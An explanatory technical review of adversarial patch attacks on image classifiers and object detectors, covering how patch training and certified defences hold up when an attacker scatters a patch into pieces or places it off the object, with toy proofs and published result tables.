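# Multiple, scattered and off-object adversarial patches against models trained on single patches

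## Patch attacks, patch training and the ways a test patch can differ

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or digital, that makes a computer-vision model misread an image. It tends to look like a sticker covered in garish noise, but a neural network may give it more weight than everything else in the picture. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues printed the first universal patch, a single pattern that works across many images. When they placed the sticker on a table next to a banana, an image classifier classified the image as a toaster.

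One way to defend a model against adversarial patches is patch training, in which the training images contain patches that the trainer has optimised against the model. The trainer usually uses one unbroken square or rectangle per image or per object. An attacker could instead split the same area into several pieces, or place the patch in the background, away from the object. How much robustness the model keeps in either case is mostly an empirical question, though mathematics can help with parts of it.

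Patch attacks differ from an older style of attack, which changes every pixel of the image by an amount too small to notice, often 4 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The older attack needs access to the image file after the camera has produced it, because nobody can make such small, precise changes across a whole physical scene. A patch changes few pixels but may give them any colour, so an attacker can print it and stick it somewhere in the scene. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that patches are easier to notice, but add that people seldom watch the images such systems receive.

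*AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, print artefacts and sensor noise as the main obstacles to attacks with printed patches. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes an outdoor trial in which experimenters fixed a four-foot-square patch to the roof of a Jeep, flew a drone over it and found no frame in which the patch worked as intended. Most tests of patch training paste the pattern directly into the image file instead of printing it. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) argue that this favours the attacker, who avoids these obstacles, and that robustness to a pasted patch is therefore a lower bound on robustness to a printed one.

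### The mask

One line describes how a patch enters an image:

`x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d`

Here x is the original image, an array of numbers between 0 and 1 with one number per pixel and colour channel. The pattern d and the mask m are arrays of the same size, and every entry of m is either 0 or 1. The star means multiplication entry by entry. The result x', which is the model's input, matches the pattern where m is 1 and the original image everywhere else.

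The attacker's pixel budget is the number of pixels where m equals 1. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) used 8×8 squares on 32×32-pixel images, a budget of 64 pixels out of 1,024, or 6.25 per cent. With three colour channels, the attacker can tune 192 numbers.

The ones in m don't have to touch each other, although Rao and colleagues assumed a square. The same formula covers a mask with four separate groups of ones and a mask whose ones all lie on the background. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, describe a patch attacker by the number, size, shape and location of the patches and by the range of pixel values allowed. A defender who trains on one square has already fixed most of these properties.

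### How patch training works

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is a min-max problem:

`min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed x' of L(f(x'; w), y) ]`

The model f has weights w, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to y. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to an image that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the loss is small for every allowed change to an image, no allowed attack can fool the model on that image.

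The defender defines the set of allowed changes before training starts, and the training is meant to protect only against changes in that set. For example, if the set is "one 8×8 square with any content", it doesn't include four small squares in the corners of the image. Even within the set, the protection is approximate, because no one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so trainers use a reasonably strong attack instead.

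Each training step begins with a position for the patch. The trainer may always use the same corner, pick a spot at random, or search for a position where the model's loss is high, which is called location optimisation. Wu and colleagues slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and keep the position where the loss is highest. Rao and colleagues try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right after each change to its pattern, and keep the move that raises the loss most.

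The trainer then optimises the pattern, which starts as random colours in the recipe of Rao and colleagues. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to d, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. The trainer moves every value under the mask a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, then clips it to the range from 0 to 1. This is gradient ascent, and Rao and colleagues run 25 rounds of it per image during training, keeping the model's weights frozen during those rounds.

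The trainer updates the model's weights only after the patch is finished, changing them to lower the loss on the patched image. In this recipe, half of each batch consists of clean images so that the model keeps its ordinary accuracy. The next batch needs new patches because the old ones were optimized against weights that have since changed. This training is slow, and location search makes it slower because trying four directions requires four extra passes through the network in every round.

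Rao and colleagues also kept their patches out of the central 10×10 pixels, where they assumed the object's essential features were. The patches their classifier learned from were therefore often beside the object.

### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

A classifier gives an image one label, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. One street scene may need dozens of boxes. An attacker can try to make the detector miss real objects (a blindness attack) or report objects that are not there.

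The extra objects make patch training harder. An 8×8 patch has 625 possible positions in a 32×32 image, so a trainer could try them all. But if an image holds five people, each with a patch and a hundred candidate positions, there are ten billion joint placements. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) allow a patch on every object. They say that methods built for classifiers transfer badly to detectors partly because finding several good positions at once takes a lot of computation.

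Detector trainers therefore tend to choose the patch's position partly at random. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) first optimise patches against a frozen detector, then retrain the detector with a patch pasted, with a probability of 25 per cent, at a random position inside a person's box. They warn that if patches appear too often, the detector starts to treat the patch as part of a person. Li and colleagues also vary the position within the box, because a patch at a constant spot would reveal where the box's edges are. Both methods put the patch on or very near the object. A patch in the far background therefore differs more from what these detectors were trained on than from what Rao and colleagues' classifier was trained on, since that classifier's training images rarely had a patch near the centre.

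Classifiers are usually scored by robust test error, the share of test images that the model gets wrong either without an attack or under one. If a classifier misreads 90 of 1,000 clean images and the attack makes it misread another 310, its robust test error is 40 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the strength of the attack, so a low error may only mean that the attack was weak. One patch-trained model of Rao and colleagues showed 16.8 per cent under a light attack with three attempts per image, and 60.9 per cent when they gave the attack more rounds and 33 attempts, counting an image as lost if any attempt worked. The demanding test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises with full knowledge of the defence.

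A score for detectors must account for both missed objects and false boxes. Overlap is the area that a predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. A prediction counts as correct if its overlap exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a picture contains ten people and the detector draws eight correct boxes and four wrong ones, its precision is 67 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. Accepting less confident predictions usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as one number between 0 and 1, and mAP is the mean AP over classes. Higher values are better for both, unlike robust test error, where lower is better.

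Two AP figures are comparable only if they were computed the same way. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that the COCO benchmark, a large collection of everyday scenes, averages AP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than using a single threshold of 0.5.

Covering part of a person makes the person harder to detect. When Bayer and colleagues pasted grey squares with no adversarial content onto their images, the AP of an ordinary detector fell from 0.59 to 0.52, so they attribute only the loss beyond that to the attack. Tests of scattered patches need the same control, with the grey squares arranged like the patches, because four small squares hide different parts of a body than one large square does, and a square on the background may hide nothing.

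### Number, spread and placement

A test patch can differ from the training patch in three purely geometric ways: there can be more patches than in training, the pieces can be further apart, or the patch can be away from the object. From here on, scattered patches are two or more separate regions that share one pixel budget, and an off-object patch is a patch that does not overlap the object it is meant to disturb.

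An experimenter who changes several of these at once learns little about any of them. Take a model whose training patches were single 8×8 squares on the object. The same 64 pixels also make four 4×4 squares, and the possible tests look like this:

| Test layout | Separate regions | Pixels | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8×8 square on the object | 1 | 64 | none |
| Four 4×4 squares on the object, one pixel apart | 4 | 64 | number |
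| Four 4×4 squares on the object, far apart | 4 | 64 | number and spread |
| One 8×8 square on the background | 1 | 64 | placement |
| Four 4×4 squares in the image corners | 4 | 64 | number, spread and probably placement |
| Four 8×8 squares on the object | 4 | 256 | number, area and spread |

Even the cleanest comparison changes more than the number of patches. The four small squares need gaps between them, because without gaps they would form the original 8×8 square. Splitting the square also doubles the total length of edge between pattern and picture, from 32 pixels to 64. The corner layout changes both the spacing of the pieces and their position relative to the object, because the easiest way to spread pieces out in a small image is to move them off the object. Mixed placements also make effects hard to separate in detector tests. Bayer and colleagues put patches at the centre of people's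 boxes half the time and, also half the time, add a copy at a random place in the image. They report a single AP figure, so we cannot tell which copy lowered it.

Area is the easiest factor to get wrong when comparing patch attacks. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) reports that attacks on a small model that reads handwritten digits succeeded 19 per cent of the time with one 4×4 patch and 80 per cent with one 8×8 patch. *Area is all you need* (2023) concludes from tests on object detectors that total area explains more of a patch's effect than whether the attacker optimised it for a small size. So if four 8×8 patches fool a model that withstood one, the obvious explanation is the larger area, which is now a quarter of a 32×32 image.

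Tests with multiple patches can keep either the total area or the area per patch constant. Byrd Victorica and colleagues do both in their work on *SpaNN*, a tool that flags images containing patches. For object detectors, they compare one patch covering 20 per cent of a person's bounding box with two covering 10 per cent each, so the total area stays the same. For classifiers, every patch measures 32×32 pixels, so the total area doubles with two patches and quadruples with four.

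Giving each patch the same area is a fair model of an attacker who prints more copies of one sticker, but it can't isolate the effect of number because the total area grows with each patch. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each image into a 7×7 grid and attack up to four cells. Their targets are ordinary models that answer questions about images, and the score measures how closely the answer matches the attacker's chosen text. For one model, BLIP-2, the score rose from 0.678 with one cell to 0.862 with four, while the area rose from about 2 to 8 per cent of the image. When they used four cells on coarser and finer grids, the area ranged from about 5 to 16 per cent, but the score ranged only from 0.849 to 0.881. This hints that number has a benefit beyond area, but the evidence is weak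 because the attack stops once the score passes 0.8, which compresses the differences between high scores.

### Why an attacker would depart from the rectangle

Wu and colleagues, who proposed training on a single rectangle, acknowledged that this shape is the defender's simplification. They wrote that real obstructions need not be rectangular or have fixed dimensions. In their account, physical attackers want to avoid looking suspicious, which limits how much they can cover but not necessarily the patch's shape or location.

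Known attacks support this. One attack that Wu and colleagues studied prints the pattern on eyeglass frames. Another early attack puts two stickers on a stop sign, and DPatch, one of the first patches against object detectors, sits in the upper-left corner of the image, as *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) recounts. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that suppresses nearly every detection in an image, including those of objects far from the patch, so the attacker never has to touch the objects.

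Defences have been slower to adapt. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that most existing methods for detecting or removing patches assume, explicitly or implicitly, a single patch per object or even per image. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note more broadly in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that a defence often works only against particular types of attack.

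A patch-trained model does not necessarily fail when the patch's shape changes. Classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained on rectangles held up well against both eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers. But the frames were smaller than the training rectangles, covering 6.5 per cent of the picture rather than roughly 10 per cent. Both the frames and the stickers also sat on the object the model had to recognise, so neither test measured robustness to a patch in the background.

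## Mathematical arguments and certified guarantees

A model can resist a single patch with any pattern in any position and still fail when the attacker cuts that patch into pieces, as a toy model with one row of pixels proves.

### A strip of 16 pixels

Suppose an image is a strip of 16 pixels, numbered 1 to 16. The model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and its label is correct as long as the score is above zero. Without an attack, the score is 10. The attacker may change four pixels. Changing pixel 1, 5, 9 or 13 lowers the score by up to 3, and changing any other pixel has no effect.

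A block of four neighbouring pixels has 13 possible positions. Each position contains exactly one of the sensitive pixels (1, 5, 9 and 13), because they are four apart. The attacker's best block therefore lowers the score from 10 to 7 and the label stays correct, which proves robustness to any one block. But if the attacker changes all four sensitive pixels separately, the score falls by 12, to −2, and the label is wrong.

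Both attacks use four pixels. Two separate pieces can lower the score by at most 6 and three by at most 9, so the model fails only when a fourth is added. A single block would have to be 13 pixels long to do the same damage.

Training this model on block patches would do little to repair it. The worst block gives a logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), of about 0.0009, which leaves training almost nothing to reduce. The four separate pixels give a loss of about 2.1, but they never appear in training. Limited placement can cause the same problem. If training never puts a block on pixels 13 to 16, the patched images don't limit how far those pixels can lower the score.

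The strip example shows that robustness against one block does not in general imply robustness against scattered pieces. Whether real networks resemble the strip is an empirical question. If a network's most sensitive pixels are close together, an attacker gains little by splitting the patch.

### A model that the block hurts more

The strip's score is linear, so the effect of each pixel doesn't depend on the others. An attacker who can choose any four pixels therefore takes the four most damaging ones, and no block of four can do more damage. Neural networks are not linear, and in them a block can do more harm than scattered pixels.

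Suppose the strip's model instead contains units that each take four neighbouring pixels as input. A unit adds up the changes in its pixels, where each change is at most 1, then subtracts 3 and outputs zero if the result is negative. Each point of output lowers the score by 12. A block that changes four neighbours by 1 each makes one unit output 4 − 3 = 1, so the score falls from 10 to −2. If the four changed pixels are spaced four apart, each unit's sum is at most 1, so every unit outputs zero and the score stays at 10.

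Convolutional networks, a standard family of image models, consist largely of units like these, which take a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood and cut it off at a threshold. The learned weights determine which attack is stronger, so mathematics alone can't settle the question for a trained model.

### When robustness to one attack implies robustness to another

A model that resists every attack in a set also resists every attack in any subset. If an attacker may place four 4×4 squares anywhere, including edge to edge, the squares can form an 8×8 square, so a model that resists all four-piece attacks must also resist any single 8×8 patch. Resisting every single-patch attack doesn't guarantee resisting every four-piece attack. If the rules require gaps between the pieces, neither set of attacks contains the other, and the two toy models show that a model can have either kind of robustness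 without the other.

Equal area does not guarantee containment either. On a 224×224 image, a square with 2 per cent of the pixels is about 32 pixels wide, and one with 1 per cent is about 22 pixels wide. Two of the smaller squares side by side make a 22×44 rectangle, which can't cover a 32×32 square. A proof that holds for any two 1 per cent squares therefore need not hold for one 2 per cent square.

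*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who controls a square may change only some of its pixels, so a guarantee for the square covers every shape that fits inside it, including separate pieces. For example, a guarantee against 9×9 patches covers four 4×4 squares with one-pixel gaps, because they fit inside a 9×9 square, but four squares in the corners of an image fit only inside a square as large as the image.

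### Counting the placements

An n×n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible positions in an m×m image, so in a 32×32 image an 8×8 patch has 625 positions and a 4×4 patch has 841. Four 4×4 patches have about 841⁴/24 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ placements, including those in which patches overlap. The division by 24 is needed because the same four positions can be listed in 24 orders.

On hardware that classifies 10,000 images a second, trying all 625 positions of the single patch on one training image would take a sixteenth of a second. Trying every placement of the four small patches on that image would take 24 days.

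The raw count exaggerates the difficulty, since moving a patch by one pixel usually changes little. But the gap remains large even if patches may occupy only non-overlapping grid cells, where the 8×8 patch has 16 positions and the four 4×4 patches have 635,376 joint placements. Drawing one random placement per image in each of 200 passes over the data would use each of the 16 positions about 12 times per image. The same number of draws would cover at most 0.03 per cent of the joint placements, so robustness to the rest would have to come from generalisation.

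Chiang and colleagues measured how sampling patch positions during training affects certified accuracy for a single patch. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful patch. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, using a provable bound on the damage from a 5×5 patch instead of an actual attack. Checking all 784 positions during training gave 22.0 per cent and took 45.8 GPU-hours. Ten random positions per step gave 18.6 per cent in 0.8 hours, while one random position gave only 6.1 per cent. The shorter training time also let them train a larger network, which reached 30.3 per cent. Sampling about 1 per cent of the positions can therefore retain most of the certified accuracy for one patch, but ten draws from the 2 × 10¹⁰ placements of multiple patches cover a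 far smaller fraction.

Searching for a bad placement is more efficient than drawing one at random. The trainer could fix the worst position for the first patch, then the second, and so on, which takes 4 × 841 = 3,364 evaluations. On the 16-pixel strip, this one-at-a-time search finds the worst attack. It can fail on the model with the four-pixel units, where the first three pixels have no effect and so can't guide the search.

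### Votes from column bands

Certified defences establish robustness by proof rather than by testing a sample of attacks. Most cover a single patch of a stated size anywhere in the image, including the background, but usually not a second patch.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced derandomised smoothing, one way to obtain such a proof. The classifier receives only one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. A 32×32 image has 32 bands, one starting at each column, and bands that run over the right edge continue on the left. Each band can produce a vote for one class, several or none, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

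A patch can change a band's vote only if the two overlap. For bands of width s, a patch of width m that starts at column i overlaps the m + s − 1 bands that start at columns i − s + 1 to i + m − 1. With m = 8 and s = 4, the patch overlaps 11 bands. In the worst case, all 11 votes move from the correct class to the same rival, which shrinks the lead by 22. If the correct class leads by more than 22 votes, as in a vote of 28 to 4, no 8×8 patch can change the result.

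Levine and Feizi used bands of width 4 on CIFAR-10 and tested 5×5 patches. Such a patch touches only 8 bands, so certification requires a lead of about 16 votes. Certified accuracy was 57.6 per cent, and accuracy on clean images was 83.8 per cent.

A patch of width 4 touches seven bands, so four such patches touch 28 different bands if they are far enough apart horizontally. A certificate then requires a lead of 56 votes, but there are only 32 bands, so no image can be certified, however accurate the classifier is. Three patches also make certification impossible, because they touch 21 bands and require a lead of 42. Two patches touch 14 bands and require a lead of 28, which a vote of 30 to 2 would just reach, ignoring ties.

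The guarantee here depends on how far the patches spread horizontally. Four 4×4 patches stacked in the same four columns touch only seven bands, fewer than one 8×8 patch does, so the guarantee for a single 8×8 patch covers them even if one is at the top of the image and another at the bottom.

The missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. The proof assumes that the attacker can change the vote of every band that a patch touches, but a 4×4 piece may fail to change the vote of a band 32 pixels tall. Only experiments can show how much accuracy such classifiers actually lose under one to four patches.

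Levine and Feizi also tried small square windows instead of bands. The same argument applies, but an m×m patch now touches (m + s − 1)² of the 1,024 s×s windows. With 4×4 windows, one 8×8 patch touches 121 and four 4×4 patches touch up to 196, so both certificates remain possible, but each vote rests on only 16 pixels. Windows of 12×12 show the classifier much more, but the counts rise to 361 and 900, which again makes the certificate for scattered patches impossible.

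A small example in their work shows why the defence depends on contiguity. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, a classifier given four randomly chosen pixels has a 46 per cent chance of receiving part of the patch, compared with 25 per cent for a classifier given one random 2×2 window. If the attacker spreads the nine pixels out so that no window contains two of them, each pixel lies in four windows, and the attacker reaches 36 of the 64 windows, or 56 per cent. The chance for four random pixels stays at 46 per cent because it depends only on how many pixels the attacker controls, so the window is now the worse choice.

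*Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises the same concern about medical images, where artefacts may be irregular or spread over several regions, so assumptions about patch size and placement may not hold.

### Masks for one patch and for several

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that masks parts of the image and can protect any image classifier. The defender applies these masks, which are separate from the attacker's mask m in the patch formula. At least one mask must hide the whole of any patch of the assumed size, wherever it lies. The default set has 36 overlapping masks in a 6×6 arrangement.

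PatchCleanser first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a copy's label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns that label. If no copy's label does, it returns the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to be correct on the clean image under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, plus the 36 single masks. If the image passes this test, the proof that no patch can succeed has three steps:

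- At least one first mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the 36 copies can't all agree on a wrong label.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
- If the correct label is in the minority, the copy whose first mask hides the patch keeps that label under every second mask.

The first step of the argument fails when two patches are too far apart for one mask to hide both. The model may then give all 36 copies the same wrong label, which the defence would return without a second round. The argument still holds if one mask can hide both patches.

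Xiang and colleagues extend the guarantee to K patches by treating every combination of K masks as one mask. The certificate then requires the model to label the image correctly under every combination of 2K masks. For two patches and 36 masks, the first round uses 630 pairs, and the certificate involves 58,905 combinations of four different masks. For four patches, the first round uses 58,905 combinations and the certificate involves about 30 million.

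They tested this on 500 random images from each of three datasets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of it. Two squares with 1 per cent of the pixels each have the same total area as one square with 2 per cent, so the comparison keeps the pixel budget constant:

| Dataset | Certified accuracy, two 1% squares | Certified accuracy, one 2% square |
|---|---|---|
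| ImageNette | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet | 45.8% | 63.2% |

Accuracy on clean ImageNette images was nearly the same with the two-patch defence (98.8 per cent) as with the one-patch defence (99.2 per cent). The 6.4-point difference in certified accuracy corresponds to 32 of the 500 images. Those images lack a proof of robustness to two patches, but a two-patch attack on them might still fail.

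Much of the loss probably comes from the masks. With 36 masks on a 224×224 image, Xiang and colleagues' sizing formula gives masks 64 pixels wide for a 2 per cent patch and 55 pixels wide for a 1 per cent patch. Two of the larger masks hide up to 16 per cent of the image, while four of the smaller ones hide up to 24 per cent. The classifier has to recognise the object from what is left. This would explain why the loss is greater on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

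Not knowing the patch's shape lowers certified accuracy about as much as adding a second patch. To defend against every rectangular patch of up to 1 per cent of the pixels, from thin strips to squares, Xiang and colleagues used masks for six rectangles, chosen so that any such patch fits inside at least one of them. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent when they assumed a square patch.

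None of these figures measures patch training, because the classifiers learned from images with blank squares cut out, not from adversarial patches. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to patch training by choosing the masks that raise the classifier's loss most. Trying all 666 single masks and pairs for every training image would be too slow, so the method chooses the worst first mask and then the worst second one, which takes 71 passes through the network. On ImageNet, this training raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a 3 per cent patch from 58.1 to 62.3 per cent. Since this one-at-a-time search worked for pairs of masks, it is a plausible shortcut for several adversarial patches too.

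Most later work on masking still starts from one patch. *PatchCURE* (2023) uses the same rule of K and 2K masks and reports some certified robustness to two patches. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is faster and needs only one round of masking, but it assumes a single solid rectangle of known size. Its masks cover every possible patch position at least k times, but this does not mean they cover k patches at once. If two patches are far apart, no masked copy hides both.

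Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, also define an attack as one contiguous square, but they have to consider two patches because they want to certify images that arrive after deployment. Such an image may already contain a patch, and they must prove that adding another can't change the label. They conclude that existing masking defences would need two masks at a time to detect two patches and four to recover the correct label. Their own defence uses up to four masks, and they report a certified accuracy of 35.1 per cent on already patched ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

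Certificates can gain more from the single-patch assumption when an image contains several objects. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certificates to classifiers that list every class present in an image. In one example, an image contains a dog, a bicycle and people. None of the three classes can be certified alone, but the dog and bicycle are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner and the people to one near the top. Since one patch can't be in both places, the classifier must still recognise at least one class. On COCO images, this argument raised certified average precision from 41.8 to 44.9 per cent. An attacker with two patches could use both places, so this gain holds only against a single patch. The basic certificate, which checks each class separately, can still extend to several patches if the underlying defence does.

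### Merging distant patches

PatchGuard, an earlier defence (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), uses local features that each depend on a small window of the image, for example 17×17 pixels, and contribute evidence for each class. A small patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches. These form one compact group, so for each class the defence removes the group with the most evidence and adds up the remaining evidence.

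The simplest extension to several patches is to draw one region around all of them and treat it as a single large patch, so that the existing proof applies unchanged. But as Xiang and colleagues note, the region can become too large for useful robustness when the patches are far apart. In their single-patch tests on ImageNette, certified accuracy fell from 79.4 per cent for a 48×48-pixel patch to 50.7 per cent for a 96×96 patch. A 192×192 patch reached every local feature, and the classifier performed no better than chance. The method would therefore give no protection against two small stickers if the square around them were that large.

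Merging separate patches into one region that covers them all is wasteful, because the attacker doesn't control most of that region. With 17×17 windows spaced eight pixels apart, a 32×32 patch touches up to 36 local features. Two 22×22 patches touch up to 25 each, or 50 together. If they are in opposite corners of a 224×224 image, the merged region covers the whole image, and all 676 features must be treated as corrupt.

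Xiang and colleagues suggest removing the individual features with the most evidence instead of one compact group. This works for any number of patches, but it weakens the proof because the defence may also remove more of the evidence for the correct class. They add that when patches are far apart, the problem resembles a sparse attack, in which the attacker can change a limited number of pixels anywhere.

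Another of their examples resembles the 16-pixel strip, but with votes in place of pixels. Eleven local predictions stand in a row, with C for correct and W for wrong:

`C C W C C W C C W C C`

An image receives 8 correct votes and 3 wrong ones, and the attacker can corrupt three neighbouring predictions. A method that only counts votes can't certify the image, because three changed votes could shrink the lead of 5 by 6. But any three neighbours include one prediction that is already wrong, so the attacker can turn only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5. PatchGuard uses this spatial information and can certify the image. If the attacker could corrupt any three predictions, neighbouring or not, three correct votes could change and the wrong class would win by 6 to 5.

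Changing the shape of a single patch affects PatchGuard much less than splitting the patch does. For rectangles of roughly 2,100 to 2,300 pixels, with shapes from 16×144 to 144×16, certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0 and 80.7 per cent. The defence received the dimensions of each rectangle in advance.

### Other shapes and sparse pixels

The certified method of Chiang and colleagues is the closest of these to patch training, because it trains the network on the worst case over patch positions. For a given position, every pixel under the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, while the other pixels keep their values. The method carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a lower limit for the correct class's score and an upper limit for every other class's score. If the lower limit exceeds all the upper limits at every position, no such patch can change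 the label. The ranges are usually wider than a real patch could produce, so the method may fail to certify images that are safe.

Chiang and colleagues trained networks on squares and then certified them against other connected shapes. The results for 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were as follows:

| Shape of the test patch | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
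| Square, as in training | 30.3% | 59.7% |
| Diamond | 30.1% | 53.6% |
| Parallelogram | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Rectangle, worst case | 25.1% | 50.9% |
| Straight line | 29.0% | 32.4% |

Each percentage is a proven lower bound for its shape, because Chiang and colleagues reran the certification for each one. But no theorem guarantees that a network trained on squares will also resist lines. That transfer was observed experimentally, and it was much better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where the percentage for the line was 27 points lower than for the square. Some of the rectangles also contained slightly more pixels than the square, which accounts for part of their lower scores. All the shapes were single pieces, so the good transfer on CIFAR-10 is only weak evidence of similar transfer to patches that are far apart.

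Chiang and colleagues also certified networks against sparse attacks, the extreme case of scattering, in which the attacker may change any k pixels. In the first layer's calculation, they used each unit's k largest weights in place of the patch. On the 16-pixel strip with k = 4, this gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, the damage that the block certificate does not cover.

On MNIST, certified accuracy was 90.8 per cent against any four pixels, close to the 91.5 per cent against a 2×2 square. Robustness to scattered pixels therefore needn't lower certified accuracy much on an easy task. But the four-pixel result came from a network trained for sparse attacks, so it doesn't show that training on squares transfers to scattered pixels.

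Certified accuracy also depended heavily on the type of network. The best sparse results came from fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit takes the whole image as input. When Chiang and colleagues switched to convolutional networks, certified accuracy fell from 90.8 to 75.9 per cent on MNIST and from 25.6 to 13.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though they had enlarged the first layer's windows to tighten the bounds.

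## Experiments that move a single patch on image classifiers

Moving a patch without changing its size or shape isolates the effect of placement. In the clearest test of this kind, Rao and colleagues trained four classifiers that differed only in the method used to position the patch during training, then attacked each classifier with patches positioned by each of the four methods.

The experiments used two sets of 32×32 images, CIFAR-10 and part of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. The classifier was ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, and every patch was 8×8 pixels. Patches could not overlap the central 10×10 pixels, which left 336 of the 625 possible positions.

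### Four ways to place the training patch

The four training variants were:

- **Fixed position:** the patch's top-left corner is always three pixels from the top and left edges.
- **Random position:** the trainer draws a position for each image and keeps it while optimising the pattern.
- **Random search:** the patch starts at a random position, and after each change to the pattern the trainer tries a shift in one randomly chosen direction.
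- **Full search:** the same, but the trainer tries all four directions each time.

Each shift moves the patch and its pattern by two pixels. If no shift raises the loss, or if the best one would take the patch into the protected centre, the patch stays where it is. Over 25 rounds a patch can travel 50 pixels, more than the width of the image. But the search never accepts a shift that lowers the loss, so it can get stuck near a mediocre position when a much better one lies further away.

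At test time the attacker optimises a new pattern for each position, which is harder to resist than an old pattern moved somewhere else. *TAPDreamer* (2026) tested both on an undefended robot-control model. A patch optimised for the upper-left corner did not keep its effect when moved unchanged, but patches optimised for other positions worked.

### Results for each combination

The tables give robust test error in per cent. They also include an ordinary model and one trained on squares with random colours instead of optimised patterns. Each image received 33 attack attempts, 30 with 100 optimisation steps and three with 1,000.

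CIFAR-10:

| Training | Fixed attack | Random attack | Random-search attack | Full-search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random colours | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Fixed position | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Random position | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Random search | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| Full search | 27.9 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Traffic signs:

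| Training | Fixed attack | Random attack | Random-search attack | Full-search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Random colours | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Fixed position | 3.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Random position | 3.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| Random search | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Full search | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

On traffic signs, the error of the fixed-position model rises from 3.0 to 85.6 per cent when the patch moves to random positions. The ordinary model's results suggest that the fixed-position model had little robustness to lose. A patch at the fixed position fooled even the ordinary model on few images, perhaps because a spot near the corner covers little of a round or triangular sign, so the model could learn almost nothing from training there. At random positions, the fixed-position model did only about 10 points better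 than the ordinary model and worse than the model trained on random colours. Rao and colleagues take the last comparison as a hint that the location of training patches may matter more than their content.

CIFAR-10 is a better test of transfer, because a patch at the fixed position harmed the ordinary model as much as a patch anywhere else. Fixed-position training lowered the error by 36.5 points at the trained position and by 17.9 points at random positions, so about half of the benefit transferred.

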